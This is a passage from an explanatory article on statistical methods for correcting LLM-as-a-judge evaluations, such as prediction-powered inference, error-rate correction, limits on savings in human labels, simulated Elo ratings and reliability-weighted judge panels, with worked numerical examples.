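A second judge can also expose self-preference, but both judges may favor markdown, so their agreement doesn't rule out inflated scores. The most direct check is to read a random sample of the model's wins, along with any wins where its answer was much shorter or longer than the anchor's. A win is suspect if the judge's choice is hard to explain from the content.

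The developer can calculate the correlation between models' scores and their average answer length across a whole leaderboard. On Arena-Hard, style control reduced this correlation (Spearman's rho) from 0.125 to −0.025. It was already low before the correction, even though asking Llama for detail had raised its score by nine points. A single developer may therefore still be able to raise a model's score by making its answers longer, even when the correlation across models is low.

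Comparisons with other kinds of test are useful but harder to interpret. Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2025) found in *Style Outweighs Substance* that judges' preferences did not correlate with more concrete measures of alignment. A model can therefore do well with a judge and badly on a test of facts even if nobody manipulated the score. A large gap between the judge's ranking and human votes on the publicly available model is stronger evidence of manipulation. The votes should date from after the model's release, because companies can test several private variants on Arena, as Singh and colleagues showed, and enter the one whose style voters like best.

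## Using a small number of human labels to correct the judge

A small set of human labels can correct the judge's average error whatever its cause, whereas length and style control remove only biases that someone has already identified and can measure. The judge compares every pair of answers, and people label a random sample of the same pairs. The developer measures the difference between the judge's win rate and the human one on that sample, then subtracts it from the judge's win rate on the other pairs. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference.

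The pairs that people label must be a random sample. If people label only the pairs that were difficult for the judge, its error on those pairs is a poor estimate of its error on the rest.

### Subtracting the judge's error

Let p be the judge's win rate for a model on the n pairs without human labels. On the m pairs with labels, let p′ be the judge's win rate and h the human one. The estimate of the human win rate on all such pairs is

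θ = p − (p′ − h).

Its standard error is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n + v/m),

where v is the variance of the difference between the judge's verdict and the human label on the same pair, with each recorded as 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. Cheap judgements shrink the first term, but only human labels shrink the second.

Suppose a judge compares a new model with an old one on 1,000 prompts, and people label 100 of the response pairs. The judge matches the human label on 70 of those 100. This rate is realistic, since *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 matched 68.3% of the votes in an Arena release of about 55,000 battles.

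| | Judge prefers new model | Judge prefers old model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **People prefer new model** | 41 | 11 | 52 |
| **People prefer old model** | 19 | 29 | 48 |
| **Total** | 60 | 40 | 100 |

On the labelled pairs, the new model's win rate is 60% according to the judge and 52% according to the human labels, so the judge overrates it by 8 points. On the other 900 pairs, the judge gives it a win rate of 62%, which the correction lowers to 54%. The verdict minus the label is +1 on 19 pairs and −1 on 11, so v = 0.30 − 0.08² ≈ 0.294. The standard error is 5.7 points, and the 95% interval runs from 42.9% to 65.1%.

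That interval is wider than the one from the human labels alone, which give 52% with a margin of ±9.8 points. Subtracting the verdicts of a judge this inaccurate adds more noise than it removes. The remedy is to give the judge less weight:

θ = h + λ(p − p′).

When λ is 1 this is the plain correction, and when λ is 0 it ignores the judge. The most precise choice is

λ = Cov / ((1 + m/n) × Var),

where Cov is the covariance between verdicts and labels and Var is the variance of the verdicts. Here Cov is 0.41 − 0.52 × 0.60, or 0.098, and Var is 0.24, so λ is 0.37. The estimate becomes 52.7%, with an interval from 43.7% to 61.8%.

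This is as precise as about 117 human labels would be without a judge. The 1,000 judgements therefore save 17 labels, worth about $5 at the rate AlpacaEval's developers paid. At Claude Haiku 5.5's prices, the judgements cost 18 cents.

### Correcting from known error rates

Another method, which comes from medical statistics, starts from how often the judge is wrong in each direction. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language-model judges. The judge's sensitivity, q₁, is the share of human wins that it also calls wins. Its specificity, q₀, is the share of human losses that it also calls losses. If the true win rate is θ, the judge reports

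p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ).

Solving for θ gives

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

In the example, q₁ is 41/52, or 0.79, and q₀ is 29/48, or 0.60, so the corrected win rate is 57.1%. The denominator, known as Youden's J, is only 0.39. Dividing by such a small number magnifies every error in p, q₀ and q₁. The table compares all the methods on the same data.

| Method | Estimated win rate | 95% margin, in points | Equivalent number of human labels |
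|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, uncorrected | 62.0% | ±3.2, ignoring bias | – |
| Human labels alone | 52.0% | ±9.8 | 100 |
| Plain subtraction | 54.0% | ±11.1 | 78 |
| Subtraction with the best λ | 52.7% | ±9.1 | 117 |
| Error rates | 57.1% | ±23.5 | 17 |

The uncorrected judge gives the narrowest interval, but also the most misleading one, because it makes the new model look clearly better when the human labels are inconclusive.

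In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), Chen, Lu and colleagues proved that in large samples plain subtraction is always more precise than error-rate correction unless the judge is perfect. They also tested the methods on Arena votes for three pairs of models, using the human labels for a random 10% of battles, or 41 to 49 labels per pair. Over 1,000 random splits, the 90% intervals averaged 27 to 30 points wide with the best λ, 35 to 44 with plain subtraction and 76 to 96 with error-rate correction. In three of the six combinations of judge and model pair, the uncorrected judge's interval never contained the true win rate.

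The test doesn't show that using the judges reduced the number of human labels needed. With 41 to 49 human labels and no judge, the standard formula would give a 90% interval 23 to 26 points wide, slightly narrower than the best corrected interval.

Lee and colleagues examined when a judge with error-rate correction is better than the human labels alone. If the two models are evenly matched and the judge's error rates are equal in both directions, the judge has to agree with people on at least 85% of pairs, even with unlimited judgements. None of the seven judges they tested on Arena battles met the general condition, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1 mini met it on AlpacaEval's data.

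Error rates have the advantage that a developer may be able to reuse them for another model. Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.6, and the labels come from a model that wins 50% of the time. The judge's estimate is 60%, which is 10 points too high. For a better model that wins 70% of the time, the judge's estimate is 68%. Subtracting the earlier 10-point error would give 58%, while the error-rate formula gives the correct 70%.

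This correction works only if the judge makes each kind of mistake at the same rate for every model. If the judge recognises 90% of one model's wins instead of the usual 80%, and that model's true win rate is 50%, the judge reports 65% and the formula returns 62.5%. If a second model also wins 50% but the judge recognises its wins at the usual rate, the correction widens the gap between the two models from 5 points to 12.5, although their true win rates are equal.

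Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this problem in real data. Two judges marked answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam. In biology, the judge Mistral Large had a J of 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. A comparison that reused one set of error rates for both models ranked the worse model first with high confidence. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between the two before trusting a correction. Measuring J for each model requires labels for both, which removes much of the saving from reuse.

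### Why the saving in labels is limited

With the best λ and unlimited judgements, each human label is worth

1 / (1 − r²)

labels, where r is the Pearson correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that no unbiased method can do better with randomly chosen labels and win-or-loss verdicts, unless it also uses information about the prompts. More judgements cannot raise this limit. In the worked example, r² is 0.16, so even a million judgements would make the 100 labels worth only 119.

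The next table shows how much 100 human labels are worth when combined with unlimited judgements from the judge. It assumes that the two models are evenly matched and that the judge makes equally many mistakes in each direction.

| Judge's agreement with people | Best λ | Plain subtraction | Error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 119 | 83 | 19 |
| 80% | 156 | 125 | 56 |
| 90% | 278 | 250 | 178 |
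| 95% | 526 | 500 | 426 |

Dorner and colleagues' best-known result is that a judge can't reduce the number of labels needed by more than half when the evaluated model is at least as good as the judge. This holds because r² is at most one half when the judge's agreement with the true labels is at least 50% but no higher than the evaluated model's score.

An exam with right and wrong answers shows why. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, and the judge misgrades 10 of the answers. The judge's verdicts are most useful if it rejects all 10 wrong answers and also 10 correct ones. Half of its rejections are then false alarms, r² is 0.44 and each label is worth 1.8. Because the judge makes as many mistakes as the model, its verdicts give only a rough estimate of how many the model made. If the two keep making equal numbers of mistakes as the model's score approaches 100%, the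 value of a label in this best case approaches two.

In practice, the savings were usually smaller. When GPT-4 judged six models on MT-Bench, the upper limit on a human label's value was below two for all of them. On MMLU, the limit for win-or-loss verdicts exceeded two only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Dorner and colleagues also report that earlier studies of model evaluation rarely found gains above 50%.

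The factor of two does not apply in every case:

- **The judge is better than the model.** A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model can make each label worth up to four. This may happen when checking an answer is much easier than producing it, or when the developer has enough data to train a specialised judge.
- **People don't label a random sample.** Labelling more of the pairs where the judge is least reliable, and reweighting the results, can save more. In the researchers' tests on strong models, though, adding a judge to this kind of sampling rarely did better than a factor of two either.
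- **The developer accepts some bias.** The proof covers only methods that are correct on average for every model. A developer who knows that the judge has the same bias towards two models can compare them without measuring it.

The theorem also doesn't cover pairwise comparison between similar models, because the "score" there is a win rate of about 50%, and almost any useful judge agrees with people more often than that. Disagreement between people sets a different limit. If two people agree on a share a of pairs and the models are evenly matched, even a judge that predicted exactly what percentage of people prefer each answer could make each human label worth only 1/(2(1 − a)) labels used without a judge. When a is 80%, as in the MT-Bench study, the limit is 2.5.

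*Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) extends the method from a single win rate to a whole ranking. This version accounts for sites, such as Arena, that choose which models to compare partly based on earlier votes. It gives less weight to votes on pairs that appear often and sets a separate λ for each pair of models, so the judge has little influence on comparisons it does poorly.

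In large samples, the method's overall variance is never higher than with human votes alone. In synthetic tests, it reduced the cost of comparisons by up to 53% without losing precision, because the site could show expensive models less often. But Sargent and colleagues proved that if a pair's share of the votes falls towards zero, the estimate of its win rate improves more slowly, because human votes are noisy and even a very good judge can't predict each one.

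### Simulated Elo ratings

Developers who can't pay for new labels can reuse votes that Arena has already released. The JudgeArena software from Lushtaku and colleagues uses them to estimate the rating a new model would get:

1. The new model answers prompts from 1,000 existing Arena battles.
2. The judge compares each answer with a stored answer from one of the original models.
3. The software fits a Bradley–Terry model to the judged battles and the human votes together.

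The fit uses JudgeArena's graded verdicts, so a 65% chance that the new model's answer is better counts as 0.65 of a win and 0.35 of a loss.

To test graded verdicts, the researchers had Gemma 4 31B judge 2,000 battles covering 20 models and compared the resulting ratings with ratings from human votes. The judge's ratings were off by an average of 54 Elo points per model, clearly less than when its verdicts counted only as wins or losses.

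An error of 54 points is large for comparing similar models, since it is about as large as the whole range of ratings among Arena's top 50 models. If people are equally likely to prefer either of two models, but one model's rating is 54 points too high, the formula predicts that it will win 1/(1 + 10^(−54/400)), or about 58%, of the time instead of 50%. Some of the error may come from the human ratings, since 200 votes per model would leave a margin of about ±48 points.

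The simulated ratings are more useful for placing a model roughly among weaker and stronger ones. When Lushtaku and colleagues rated eight open-weight models this way, the scores ran from 357 for EuroLLM 1.7B to about 1,100 for Qwen 3.5 9B. The order of those two is clear, but the scores for Olmo 3 7B and its reasoning version, 854 and 886, are too close to show which is better.

This method uses human votes to establish how strong the opponents are, not to correct the judge. Nobody votes on the new model's answers, so if the judge overrates the new model, its rating will be too high.

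### Weighting judges by their reliability

Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, use several judges and no human labels at all. Their method adds one number for each judge to the Bradley–Terry model:

P(judge k prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−γₖ(a − b))).

Here a and b are the models' strengths, and γₖ measures how clearly judge k distinguishes strong models from weak ones. The software estimates the strengths and the γ values together from the judges' verdicts. A judge whose choices fit the overall ranking gets a high γ and more influence, while one that chooses almost at random gets a γ near zero.

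In one test with eight judges, γ was 3.51 for Kimi K2 Thinking Turbo and 0.046 for a version of Llama 70B trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. If two models' strengths differed by 0.3, Kimi would pick the stronger one 74% of the time and the Llama model would pick it 50.3% of the time.

On Arena battles between 20 models from 2023, with ten judges, the weighted ranking had a Spearman's rho of 0.9955 with the human ranking, compared with 0.9699 when all judges counted equally. These correlations are equivalent to 3 and 20 swaps of neighbouring models, respectively. Both are high partly because the models ranged in ability from LLaMA-13B to GPT-4. Weighting also made the confidence intervals 5.4% narrower.

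The method can't detect a bias that the judges share, because it measures each judge's reliability against the ranking the judges produce. Suppose nine judges prefer model A because it uses more headings, and a tenth prefers model B, as people do. The method ranks A first and rates the tenth judge as less reliable. Adding verdicts would narrow the interval around the wrong answer. Xu and colleagues assume that judges' errors are independent once the judges' reliability and the models' strengths are known, and leave shared biases to future work. But judges often make the same errors, which is why the panel of nine judges discussed earlier was worth only about two independent ones.

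Weighting is a good way to limit a weak judge's influence on a panel, but it can't replace human labels. If a random sample of human labels shows that every judge makes the same error, the developer can subtract that shared bias.

### More human labels or a better judge

A developer can start by collecting human labels for about 100 randomly chosen pairs for each model and calculating r² and J. The developer can use the same labels to test any number of judges, and running another cheap judge on 100 pairs costs a few cents. If the developer picks the best of many judges, some of its measured advantage will be luck, so the final correction should use fresh labels.

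The number of human labels to buy depends on the precision required. For two evenly matched models, a margin of error of ±3 points takes about 1,070 human labels without a judge. With unlimited judgements and the best λ, it takes about 900 if the judge agrees with people 70% of the time and 680 if it agrees 80% of the time. At 30 cents a label, using the 80% judge instead of the 70% judge saves about $64.

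For a small sample, a more expensive judge may not be worth its price. In the example with 1,000 judgements and 100 labels, raising the judge's agreement with people from 70% to 75% would improve precision as much as adding 10 labels, which cost about $3. Using Claude Sonnet 5.5 instead of Haiku 5.5 adds $3.42, and a more expensive judge doesn't always agree with people more often. If the labels came from experts at $5 each, the same improvement would be worth $50.

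Correcting a cheap judge can also be better value than replacing it with a frontier judge. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) compares the two approaches for finding the best few models in a group. Correcting the cheap judge found the same share of the top models for less money, except for the last few percentage points. The frontier judge found all of them for about 42 cents, so it was worth paying for when missing one mattered.

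A better judge or better instructions can help only if the current judge's agreement with people is well below the limit set by people's disagreement with each other. If it is already close to that limit, the money is better spent on more human labels. The same is true when J is close to zero for one of the models, because the judge's verdicts on that model then contain almost no information about what people prefer.
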